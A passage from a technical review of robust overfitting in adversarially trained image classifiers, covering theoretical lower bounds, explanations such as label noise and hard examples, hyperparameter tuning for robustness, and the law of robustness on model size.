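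- The true function *f*\* is bounded and has smoothness β. If β is 1 or less, this means that *f*\* changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, raised to the power β. A higher β also limits its derivatives.
- An estimator interpolates to degree δ if it comes within δ of every training label, so δ = 0 is an exact fit.

They measure an estimator by its expected squared error for the worst-case *f*\* of this kind, and ask how small any estimator can make that error.

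Without an attack, the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2β/(2β+*d*)), and earlier work showed that some exact interpolators achieve this rate. These interpolators follow a good smooth fit almost everywhere, except in narrow spikes that pass through the noisy label at each training point. New inputs rarely land in a spike, so the spikes add little to the error.

An attacker can move the input into one. For an attacker who can move the input by up to *r*, the best error for interpolators is of the order

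$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}+\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\lVert X_i-x\rVert\le r}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx$$

where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. The first two terms are what the best estimator of any kind has to pay under attack. The integral is the extra cost of interpolation.

To see where the extra term comes from, suppose the true function is zero everywhere. The label at training input *Xᵢ* is then pure noise, ξᵢ, and the estimator has to output something within δ of it. An attacker starting from *x* can move to any training input within distance *r* and will choose the one with the largest |ξᵢ|, where the error is at least |ξᵢ| − δ. This holds for any estimator that fits the labels to within δ, so changing the architecture cannot avoid the extra error.

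Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *r* is 0.01, and the model must fit the training data exactly. With 50 training examples, an attacker can reach about one training input from a typical starting point, and the noise in its label is typically about 0.7 standard deviations. With 5,000 examples, the attacker can reach about 100, and the largest noise among 100 labels is typically about 2.7 standard deviations. The extra data therefore increases the squared error roughly sixteenfold.

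Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The number of training points in reach is of the order *nr*^*d*, and for close interpolators three cases follow:

- If *nr*^*d* tends to zero, the extra cost is of the order *nr*^*d*.
- If *nr*^*d* stays above some constant, the error no longer shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.
- If *nr*^*d* exceeds a certain multiple of log *n*, the error grows like log(*nr*^*d*), and eventually a model that always predicts zero does better.

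With a loose enough fit, the extra term does not increase the order of the error. This holds if δ is at least a suitable multiple of √(log *n*), which is about the size of the largest noise among *n* labels. The model can then leave almost all of the noise unfitted.

Simulations with one input variable compared local polynomial regression, a standard smoother, with an interpolator, a version altered to pass through every training point. For one test function and 80 training examples, the median squared error without an attack was 0.072 for the smoother and 0.093 for the interpolator. Under attack with *r* at 0.05, on inputs between −2 and 2, the error was 0.158 for the smoother and 0.827 for the interpolator. For another function and *r* at 0.1, going from 80 examples to 300 lowered the smoother's error from 0.191 to 0.121 and raised the interpolator's from 1.233 to 2.246. This suggests that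 if robust error rises when practitioners add clean-looking data, the model may be fitting the noise in that data.

The same pattern appeared in a neural network trained on 300 examples to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, median squared error on unaltered test inputs rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under attack with *r* at 0.1, it more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, though this varied widely between runs. Error was lowest at epoch 30 for unaltered inputs and at epoch 20 for attacked ones.

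Peng and Yang conclude that overparameterised networks which interpolate cannot be optimally robust. The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion for image classifiers. The extra error becomes serious when the attack radius *r* is of the order *n*^(−1/*d*). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so with 50,000 training images *n*^(−1/*d*) is about 0.996 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The usual attack limit is 8/255, or 0.031, so an attacker can almost never turn one image into another. Peng and Yang acknowledge that high dimension softens the effect, and in the car experiment it was weaker with seven inputs than with two. Real images occupy a small part of the cube of possible pixel values, which could lower the critical radius, but the theorem assumes that inputs fill the cube. The theorem also concerns squared error and noisy labels. Without noise the extra error disappears,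 whereas the ridge result above does not need noise.

A second lower bound shows how much depends on the noise. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider models whose output changes by at most *L* times the distance the input moves. If σ² is now the average noise variance in the labels and *E* the squared error on unaltered training data, then under an attack of radius *r*

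$$\text{robust test error}-\text{robust training error}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{E}+Lr\big)^2$$

Robust test error is at least the noise level σ², and robust training error is at most (√*E* + *Lr*)², where *E* is the ordinary training error, *L* limits how quickly the model's output changes with its input, and *r* is the attack size. If a smooth model fits its training data closely enough that this upper limit is below σ², its robust test error must exceed its robust training error. With σ² = 0.25, *E* = 0.04 and *Lr* = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. With *Lr* = 0.3, the lower bound on the gap falls to zero, so this argument can't explain why overfitting gets worse as attacks get larger.

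### Label noise in deep networks

Both lower bounds point to wrong labels as a possible cause of robust overfitting in deep networks. Sanyal and colleagues proposed this in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2021). *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) summarises that work as showing that label noise in the training data severely harms robustness. The reasoning resembles the spike argument. A network that has learned a mislabelled picture gives the wrong answer in some region around it, and an attacker only needs to move a picture into that region.

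Donhauser and colleagues tested whether robust overfitting goes away when noise is removed from the training data. Using handwritten 1s and 3s from MNIST, they first trained networks of three widths and discarded every image that at least one network needed more than 100 epochs to fit, which should remove mislabelled and ambiguous digits. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images. Robust test accuracy still ended clearly below its peak earlier in training. So although wrong labels can make robust overfitting worse, they are not necessary for it. The test used a small network on an easy task, and the filter may have missed some bad labels.

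### Memorised hard examples

The usual training target gives the correct class a probability of 100%, even after an attack has altered the image. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that this target is too confident for images near the boundary between two classes, because the worst altered version of such an image really is ambiguous. Late in training, the network memorises these overconfident targets and becomes less robust on new images.

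The first experiment tested whether networks have the capacity to fit the training data exactly under attack. On CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy under attack, while ordinary PGD training failed to converge. The cause was unstable gradients rather than too few parameters, since PGD training succeeded when it began with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones.

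The main test changed the training targets. The program keeps a running average of the class probabilities the network has assigned to each training image, and adds a penalty when the network's output under attack departs from that average. An image the network has never classified confidently therefore keeps an uncertain target. Without the penalty, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 fell by 7.72 points between the best checkpoint and the last, from 52.64% to 44.92%. With the penalty, it fell by 0.96 points, from 55.79% to 54.83%. The penalty also raised AutoAttack accuracy at the last checkpoint from 41.84% to 49.62%. Softening every target by the same amount was much less effective, leaving a drop of 4.80 points between the best checkpoint and the last, which suggests that some images need softer targets than others.

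Liu and colleagues tested the role of those images more directly. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over a whole training run, then trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest, the 10,000 hardest or 10,000 chosen at random. Each set had equal numbers from every class. With PGD training at 8/255, the results were:

- On the easiest images, robust test error did not rise late in training.
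- On random images, the usual robust overfitting appeared.
- On the hardest images, robust test performance stayed close to guessing, even with longer training and other optimisers.

Ordinary training on the hardest images, ranked by their loss without attacks, still produced a network with useful test accuracy. The damage therefore comes specifically from fitting these images under attack. When the same researchers trained a network on all 50,000 images, it fitted the easy ones first. The loss on the hard ones fell fastest late in training, during the same epochs in which robust test error rose.

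Hard images can still be worth keeping. When training stopped early, the best checkpoint kept improving as the training set expanded from the easiest images to include harder ones. Dong and colleagues likewise found that a method that filters out suspect examples reduced overfitting but was less robust than their penalty, which keeps every example.

These are the strongest experiments on any of the proposed explanations because they change the suspected cause and observe the effect. However, their ranking does not separate the hardest images that are mislabelled from those that are merely unusual. They also identify which images reduce robustness without showing how fitting one image makes the network less robust on another. Part of the reason may be that the network's output has to change faster as its input changes. Liu and colleagues estimated an upper limit on this rate for each network,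 and after training at 8/255 it was about 39 times higher for the hardest set than for the easiest. Such limits are loose, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

### Sharp loss surfaces

Another explanation concerns the parameters. If the loss rises steeply when the parameters move a little, the small mismatch between training data and new data can make the loss on new data much higher. The loss surface around such a model is called sharp, and the surface around a less sensitive model is called flat.

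Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured sharpness in adversarially trained networks. They moved each layer's parameters in a random direction by up to half their norm, recomputed the attack on the images, and recorded the rise in loss under attack. Across many networks trained by different methods on CIFAR-10, the average rise had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss on test images. The correlation was 0.54 when they used the worst direction instead of a random one. Within a single run, sharpness began to increase when robust overfitting began, so early stopping also gives a flatter model.

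Correlation does not show which factor causes the other. Methods designed to find flat surfaces provide a better test, and Stutz and colleagues included two: adversarial weight perturbation, described in the previous section, and Entropy-SGD, a version of SGD that seeks wide valleys in the loss. Robust error here is measured under AutoAttack.

| Method | Average sharpness | Robust error, training | Robust error, test, final | Robust error, test, early stopping |
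|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.21 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 46.1% | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 43.1% | 54.3% | 53.6% |

Both methods made the surface much flatter and lowered the final test error. They also made the network fit its training data less closely, with training error more than four times as high, so the lower test error could come from either the flatter surface or the looser fit. With early stopping, Entropy-SGD did no better than ordinary training, although it found the flattest surface of all the methods compared.

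Sharpness can also rise without robust error rising. Replacing the network's activation function (the simple curve applied to each intermediate value) with one of three smoother alternatives raised average sharpness to between 1.55 and 1.71, but robust error fell slightly, to between 59.8% and 61.1%. These figures come from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Sharpness is a useful warning sign of overfitting, but on this evidence it may be a result of the close fit rather than its cause.

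### Algorithmic stability and weight norms

A more general argument comes from learning theory. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model's losses. A model trained this way can't depend heavily on chance details of its training set, so its error on new data stays close to its training error.

Attacks make training less stable. Moving the parameters slightly can change which altered image is the worst one, and the gradient then jumps. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, follow this effect through the steps of SGD. For convex losses and a constant learning rate α, their upper bound on the robust generalisation gap after *T* steps contains the term

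$$2\varepsilon\,\alpha\,L\,L_x\,T$$

where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters and *Lₓ* limits how fast its gradient changes with the input. The term is zero without an attack, grows in proportion to both the attack size and the number of steps, and does not shrink as the training set grows. An earlier stability bound by Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) did not depend on the attack size, and so could not reproduce the fact that overfitting worsens with larger attacks.

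The supporting experiment varied the attack size from 0 to 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks. The robust generalisation gap grew with attack size and was already large at 2/255. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it over the explanation from hard examples, which predicts the same result. Dong and colleagues used the absence of overfitting under small attacks as evidence for the hard-example explanation.

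An upper bound also allows the gap to grow without showing that it does, and the gap can grow without test error rising. The analysis assumes smooth losses, which common networks don't have. Its main results cover a single pass through the data, far fewer than in normal practice. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues saw robust test accuracy start to fall at about the hundredth pass.

A related approach bounds the gap by the size of the network's weights. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, prove the first such bound for networks of any depth under real worst-case attacks. For *l* layers of width *h* it is of the order

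$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod_{j=1}^{l}M_j}{\sqrt n}$$

where *B* limits the size of the inputs and *Mⱼ* the norm of the weights in layer *j*. The attack size appears only in *B* + ε. With pixel values up to 1 and ε at 8/255, it raises the bound by about 3%, which is nowhere near enough to explain the difference between standard and robust gaps. If the bound is to account for that difference, adversarial training must lead to larger weights. Xiao and colleagues report that weight norms do rise and fall with the robust generalisation gap in their experiments.

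Random labels are a hard test for any explanation of this kind, as they were for the classical account of capacity. Dong and colleagues calculated four complexity measures for networks adversarially trained on either true or random labels. Two measures based on weight norms, and one based on how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, were sometimes lower for the networks trained on random labels, although those networks generalised far worse. A small weight norm therefore does not guarantee a small robust gap. The fourth measure, the flatness of the loss around the parameters, was more reliable.

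### The complexity of robust classifiers

A robust classifier may be a much more complicated function than an accurate one. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Li, Jin and others that, even when the classes are well separated, a strictly robust classifier may need capacity that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Li and Li use the same idea to explain why networks can do well on unaltered test images while overfitting under attack. A network too small to represent the robust rule could still learn an accurate one and then memorise the region around each training image. The random-label experiment with TRADES shows that real networks are large enough to memorise in this way.

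This explains how a model can have good standard accuracy and high robust accuracy on training images but poor robust accuracy on new ones. But the exponential requirement is a worst case over possible data, and natural images may be easier. The requirement also cannot explain why robust test error rises during training. The best and last checkpoints come from the same network with the same number of parameters, so the network could represent a more robust classifier than the one it ended with. Further training moved it away from that classifier to fit the remaining training examples.

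## Setting regularisation, learning rate and other training options

If fitting the training data too closely makes a model less robust, regularisation should matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because it loosens the fit. The modern rule is to expect little from regularisation, and many practitioners reuse the weight decay, learning rate and batch size that work for standard accuracy. Those defaults are often reasonable starting points, but a small change from a good value can lower robust accuracy by several points while barely affecting standard accuracy. A search guided by standard accuracy can therefore easily miss the values that work well for robust accuracy.

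### L1 and L2 penalties

An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights, multiplied by a constant λ, to the training loss. An L2 penalty, the usual form of weight decay, uses the sum of the squared weights instead. Rice and colleagues tried four strengths of L1 penalty and six of L2 on a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 until it converged. At the best strength of each, the final robust error was 53.0% for L1 and 55.2% for L2, compared with 46.9% for early stopping. On unaltered images, early stopping had the higher error, at 18.2% compared with about 16% for both penalties.

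Strong penalties prevented robust overfitting, but only by restricting the model so much that its training and test errors were equally high. Combining a penalty with early stopping barely helped. The best checkpoint from the L2 runs had 46.4% robust error, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint without the extra penalty.

The published L2 figures contain mistakes. The main results table gives the difference between 55.2% and 46.4% as 55.2 instead of 8.8. An appendix gives the correct difference but lists the final error as 51.4% instead of 55.2%. The text gives the best λ as 0.05, but the caption of the matching graph gives 0.005. Early stopping does better whichever final error is correct, but these inconsistencies make the experiment an unreliable source for L2 settings.

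It is also weak evidence about weight decay in general. The early-stopped model already used a weight decay of 0.0005, a common value in deep learning and the weakest L2 penalty in the sweep. Most of the other values were ten times the previous one, and that spacing is too coarse to show the effect of a small change.

### Small changes in weight decay

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that 21 published set-ups for CIFAR-10 used weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. They trained a Wide ResNet with PGD-10 at each value, changing nothing else, and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. Robust accuracy was 56.6% at 0.0005 and 49.5% at 0.0001, while standard accuracy was nearly the same (86.1% and 85.9%). The seven-point difference in robust accuracy is larger than the gain reported for many new methods, so differences in weight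 decay matter when comparing published results.

The networks with less weight decay learned faster at first and began to overfit sooner. To test whether the learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 105 came too late for these networks, Pang and colleagues moved the cuts to epochs 40 and 45, before overfitting began. The networks were still less robust than those with more weight decay. With ordinary training, all three weight-decay values gave similar standard accuracy.

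Weight decay and learning rate have to be considered together, because each SGD step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to their product. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, a step shrinks the weights by 0.005%, or about 2% over an epoch of 391 steps. With a weight decay of 0.0001, they shrink by about 0.4% per epoch. Cutting the learning rate tenfold also cuts this shrinkage tenfold.

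The best value varies greatly between datasets. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, searched for it on six of them, using seven-step PGD training and early stopping. They compared the best fixed value with an adaptive method that resets the weight decay at every step *t*:

$$\lambda_t = c\,\frac{\lVert g_t\rVert}{\lVert\theta_t\rVert}$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the classification loss, θ is the vector of weights, and *c* is a constant the user chooses. With *c* at 0.022, a weight norm of 10 and a gradient norm of 0.5, the weight decay is 0.0011. If the gradient norm falls to 0.1, the weight decay falls to 0.00022. The penalty therefore keeps a constant strength relative to the loss, so neither can dominate the other.

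| Dataset | Best fixed weight decay | AutoAttack accuracy, fixed | AutoAttack accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.00211 | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.00089 | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 32.4% | 39.2% |

The best fixed values differ by a factor of 10,000, so a value tuned on CIFAR-10 may be far off elsewhere. The advantage of the adaptive method is harder to judge. Pang and colleagues reached 52.2% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005 and a slightly deeper Wide ResNet, which beats both CIFAR-10 figures in the table. Ghiasi and colleagues used a cosine learning-rate schedule. Rice and colleagues got worse best checkpoints with that schedule, so the adaptive method may partly be compensating for it.

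### Batch size, optimiser and smaller choices

Pang and colleagues then varied other options one at a time. The table gives their results for the same Wide ResNet. The baseline uses a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one.

| Change from the baseline | Standard accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
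|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| Batch size 512 | 86.3% | 50.2% | not reported |
| Batch size 512, learning rate 0.4 | 86.5% | 55.5% | not reported |
| Adam optimiser | 81.0% | 52.5% | 46.5% |
| Softplus activation | 86.6% | 56.4% | 52.7% |
| Label smoothing of 0.2 | 86.1% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
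| Batch normalisation in evaluation mode during attacks | 87.4% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Training attacks that stop soon after they succeed | 88.3% | 56.1% | 50.2% |

Weight decay and batch size are the risky options to set, because they greatly affect robust accuracy but barely change standard accuracy. Quadrupling the batch size without changing the learning rate lowered PGD-10 accuracy by 6.4 points, while standard accuracy rose slightly. Quadrupling the learning rate as well recovered most of the lost robust accuracy.

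Adam, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size, lowered both standard and PGD-10 accuracy on the Wide ResNet. On a ResNet-18 it raised standard accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered PGD-10 accuracy by 4.7, so anyone choosing by standard accuracy would have picked the less robust model. Pang and colleagues report only one starting learning rate for Adam, 0.0001, and it might do better with more tuning.

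The activation function can also affect both standard and robust accuracy. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. On a ResNet-18, switching from ReLU to tanh lowered standard accuracy from 82.5% to 80.1% and PGD-10 accuracy from 53.6% to 49.1%. However, the tanh network needed a tenth of the usual weight decay to train well, which may explain part of the drop. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, raised PGD-10 accuracy by 0.7 points on the ResNet-18 but not on the Wide ResNet.

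Batch normalisation, by contrast, mainly affects standard accuracy. It rescales the values inside a network, using averages from the current batch in training mode and stored running averages in evaluation mode. If the network stays in training mode during a PGD attack, the images from every intermediate step enter the running averages, which the network later uses on test images. Using evaluation mode for the attack raised standard accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on all six architectures Pang and colleagues tried, and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

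Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Because this can cause gradient masking, Pang and colleagues tested it with 1,000-step PGD and an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. A smoothing of 0.2 still raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under these attacks by 0.2 to 0.7 points. When they trained two TRADES models five times each, AutoAttack accuracy had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.24 points, so a gain of a few tenths in a single run could be due to chance.

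Stopping the training attacks early raises standard accuracy by 2.2 points. It lowers robust accuracy by half a point when measured with PGD-10, but by two points when measured with AutoAttack.

The weight-decay result also holds for other training methods. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by 2.0 to 3.8 points, depending on the network and set-up. Two methods that need less compute gained only 1.1 and 1.4 points. They trained for 15 and 24 epochs, which probably left less time for overfitting.

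### Learning rates for adversarial training

A fairly wide range of starting learning rates works well. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found a best robust error of 46.7% at both 0.08 and 0.1, and 47.4% at 0.06. The error rose to 48.7% at 0.3 and 51.0% at 0.5. First cutting the learning rate at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 instead of 100 raised the best robust error by at most 0.7 points.

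To save compute, some practitioners start with standard training and switch to adversarial training later. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) tested whether the second phase should keep the learning rate, momentum and batch size of the first. They ran 19,208 configurations on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using about 50,000 GPU hours. Allowing different settings in the two phases gave an average relative reduction of 5% in the best robust error and 9% in the best standard error. Their headline reductions of up to 43% and 80% are maxima over many configurations, including those with badly chosen settings in the first phase.

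The runs that improved most used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a model that already classifies well needs only small adjustments to become robust. They tested only two values for each of the three options, with at most 16 epochs per run, so their results support lowering the learning rate and batch size but not any particular values.

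Settings that do well when training uses attacks that need less computation also tend to do well with full PGD, and using these faster runs as a guide made the search for good settings up to 2.1 times faster. However, single-step training can collapse through catastrophic overfitting, which would give a good setting a bad score.

### Attackers who cannot see the model

PGD needs the model's gradients, which a real attacker may not have. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds images that fool other models and tries them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many altered images and uses its outputs to improve them. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) studied how training options affect robustness to each kind of attack. It tuned models trained on unaltered images and used adversarial training only as a comparison.

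They attacked 1,000 test images with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The transfer attack drew on ten other models, and the query attack could send 500 queries. These are the results for single ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with the comparison model in the last row:

| Training settings | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
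| Learning rate 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Weight decay 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| Weight decay 0.0005 (default) | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |
| Batch size 128 (default) | 95% | 0% | 34% |
| Best joint setting | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

A low learning rate made the network much harder to fool by transfer and easier to fool by queries. Zimmer and Karame explain this by smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradient of the loss changes as the input changes. Higher learning rates tend to produce smoother models. The attacker's own models are usually smooth as well, so their weaknesses resemble those of a smooth target and the attack transfers. For query attacks smoothness is an advantage. If the loss must rise by *c* to cause an error, the gradient has norm *G* and the largest curvature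 is σ, the size of the change an attacker needs is at least

$$\frac{c}{G}-\frac{2\sigma c^2}{G^3}$$

With *c* = 0.5 and *G* = 2, this is about 0.19 when σ is 1 and only 0.06 when σ is 3.

The evidence that weight decay and batch size affect the query half of the trade-off is less clear. The three default rows have the same settings, but their query accuracies range from 26% to 34%, so a difference of a few points means little. Neither the lowest weight decay in the table nor the largest batch size had a clear effect on a single network's query accuracy.

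A single combination of training settings can partly defend against both transfer and query attacks. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations for high standard accuracy and high accuracy under whichever attack did more damage. The best combination for a single network had a learning rate of 0.13, a weight decay of 0.00002 and a batch size of 1,024. It did well against transfer attacks but hardly better than the default against query attacks. Averaging the outputs of seven networks worked better, with 47% accuracy under transfer attacks, 46% under query attacks and 90% on unaltered images.

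Adversarial training was still far more robust, and none of these figures measures worst-case error. In *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025), an ordinarily trained baseline network classified 89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under AutoAttack. The low weight decay that blocks transfer attacks would also be a poor choice for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where Pang and colleagues found that low values lowered scores by up to seven points.

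### An order for tuning

Since the options interact and each adversarial run is expensive, it makes sense to settle those with the largest effects first:

1. Score every run by robust accuracy on validation images, at its best checkpoint. Brooks and colleagues ran one sweep of settings for DyART, a method that pushes the decision boundary away from training images. The model with the best standard accuracy had 0.01% AutoAttack accuracy, and the one with the best robust accuracy had 33.24%.
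2. Start from a recipe for adversarial training, with SGD and momentum. Recent work still does this. The robust ResNet-18 networks in *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) use a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, while the standard networks have a separate recipe.
3. Fix the batch size to suit the hardware, then tune the learning rate. If the batch size changes later, scale the learning rate with it.
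4. Tune weight decay over a wide range, in steps of about three times, and then more finely around the best value. Repeat this if the learning rate changes much.
5. Use evaluation mode for batch normalisation during attacks.
6. Try label smoothing of 0.1 or 0.2, and a smooth activation function if the network is small. Learning-rate warm-up made almost no difference for Pang and colleagues and can wait.

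The final candidates should then be tested with AutoAttack. In one set-up that Brooks and colleagues tried, the model's accuracy was 49% under an improved version of PGD but 0.13% under AutoAttack. A search that used only the improved PGD would have chosen this model over the DyART model.

Much of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10. The evidence that weight decay matters is the broadest, covering six datasets tested by Ghiasi and colleagues, but results on ImageNet are mixed. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that reducing weight decay lowered both standard and adversarial accuracy. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) started from strongly pre-trained networks of two newer types and found no value better than 0.05, the default for ordinary training of one of those types.

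Label smoothing has been less reliable. In the 2016 experiments, switching off label smoothing, dropout or both raised adversarial accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points, and in the 2023 work doubling the smoothing changed robust accuracy by only 0.2 points, up for one network and down for the other. Separate settings for the adversarial phase helped on SVHN and ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10, and the opposite effects of learning rate on transfer and query attacks also appeared on ImageNet. Pang and colleagues' results for batch size, Adam and batch-normalisation mode, and Rice and colleagues' penalty sweeps, are for CIFAR-10 only. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* that no single group of settings works well everywhere, so a new dataset needs at least a new search over learning rate and weight decay.

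## Choosing model size and dividing the compute budget

The modern rule is to prefer a large model. In experiments with deep networks, larger models have usually done better under attack too, even though fitting the training data too closely raises test error in that setting. How much better depends on when training stops, how strongly it penalises unstable predictions, where in the network the extra parameters go and how much data there is.

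### More parameters and more epochs

For ordinary training, Nakkiran and colleagues treated extra parameters and longer training as two ways to increase a model's capacity, meaning the number of examples that the training procedure can fit. The two have different effects in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues adversarially trained Wide ResNets of many widths to convergence and compared each network's best and final robust error.

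As the networks widened, the lowest robust test error during training kept falling, while the error at the end of training followed a double-descent curve. At every width, the final model was much less robust than the best checkpoint. Wide networks therefore need early stopping as much as narrow ones do, but robust overfitting is not a reason to choose a narrow network.

### The law of robustness

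There is also a theoretical argument that robust models have to be large. It concerns the Lipschitz constant *L* of a model, which is the most its output can change per unit of distance that the input moves. A small *L* means a smooth model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly. If the labels have noise variance σ² and the model's squared error on the training data is σ² − *g*, then with high probability

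$$L \gtrsim \frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* the number of values in each input and *p* the number of parameters. The symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. To fit the data below the noise level with a Lipschitz constant near 1, a model needs about *nd* parameters, which is *d* times as many as it needs just to fit the data.

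The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function stays close to its average on most inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 at random. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant *L* cannot be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so it takes the less common of these values with probability at most about exp(−*d*/*L*²). To fit the training set, the function must take that value on a large share of the *n* examples, which happens with probability at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) distinguishable functions, so for one of them to fit, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the bound.

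CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so *nd* is about 150 million. The smallest possible Lipschitz constant would be ten times higher with 1.5 million parameters than with 150 million.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of *d*. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so their effective dimension is probably far below 3,072. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 30, the requirement would fall from 150 million parameters to 1.5 million.

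Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, and called the comparison highly speculative. Robust accuracy in those experiments jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. The old rule of thumb of one parameter per training example gives 60,000, which is much too low.

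For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. That estimate assumes 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. With the effective dimension of 40 that they cite elsewhere, the same calculation gives about 560 million parameters, which robust networks had already reached. The law is therefore a poor guide to the size of any particular network.

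Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the law's size requirement, because it improves the bound by no more than a logarithmic factor. Early stopping might avoid it, because the law covers only models whose training error is below the noise level.

The original proof limits the size of the parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke showed that without this limit the law fails for networks with three layers. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had earlier conjectured that a two-layer network with *m* neurons and weights of any size has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(*n*/*m*) if it fits *n* noisy labels. A smooth fit would then need about one neuron per example. For CIFAR-10, that would mean 50,000 neurons with 3,072 incoming weights each, or about 150 million parameters again.

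Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. The output of such a network is linear except at creases, and creases in different places cannot cancel. A sharp crease always raises the Lipschitz constant, so the bound holds even when the weights are very large. Most cases with smooth activations remain open.

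### Why smoothness is not enough

A small Lipschitz constant *L* limits how far an attack can move a model's output, but the output also has to be correct by a wide enough margin. Suppose a classifier gives cats a positive score and dogs a negative one, and an attacker can move the image up to a distance *r*. The attacker cannot change a correct prediction if its score is more than *Lr* from zero. With *L* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, a cat with a score of 0.8 is safe, but one with a score of 0.3 may not be. Dividing every score by ten would make *L* ten times smaller without changing any predictions.

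A model can fit its training data exactly and have a small Lipschitz constant, yet fail to generalise. Bubeck and Sellke construct such a model to show that about *nd* parameters are enough for such a fit. The model stores every training input and puts a smooth bump around it, with a height equal to the label. In high dimensions random inputs lie far apart, so a new input almost always falls outside every bump and the model outputs zero.

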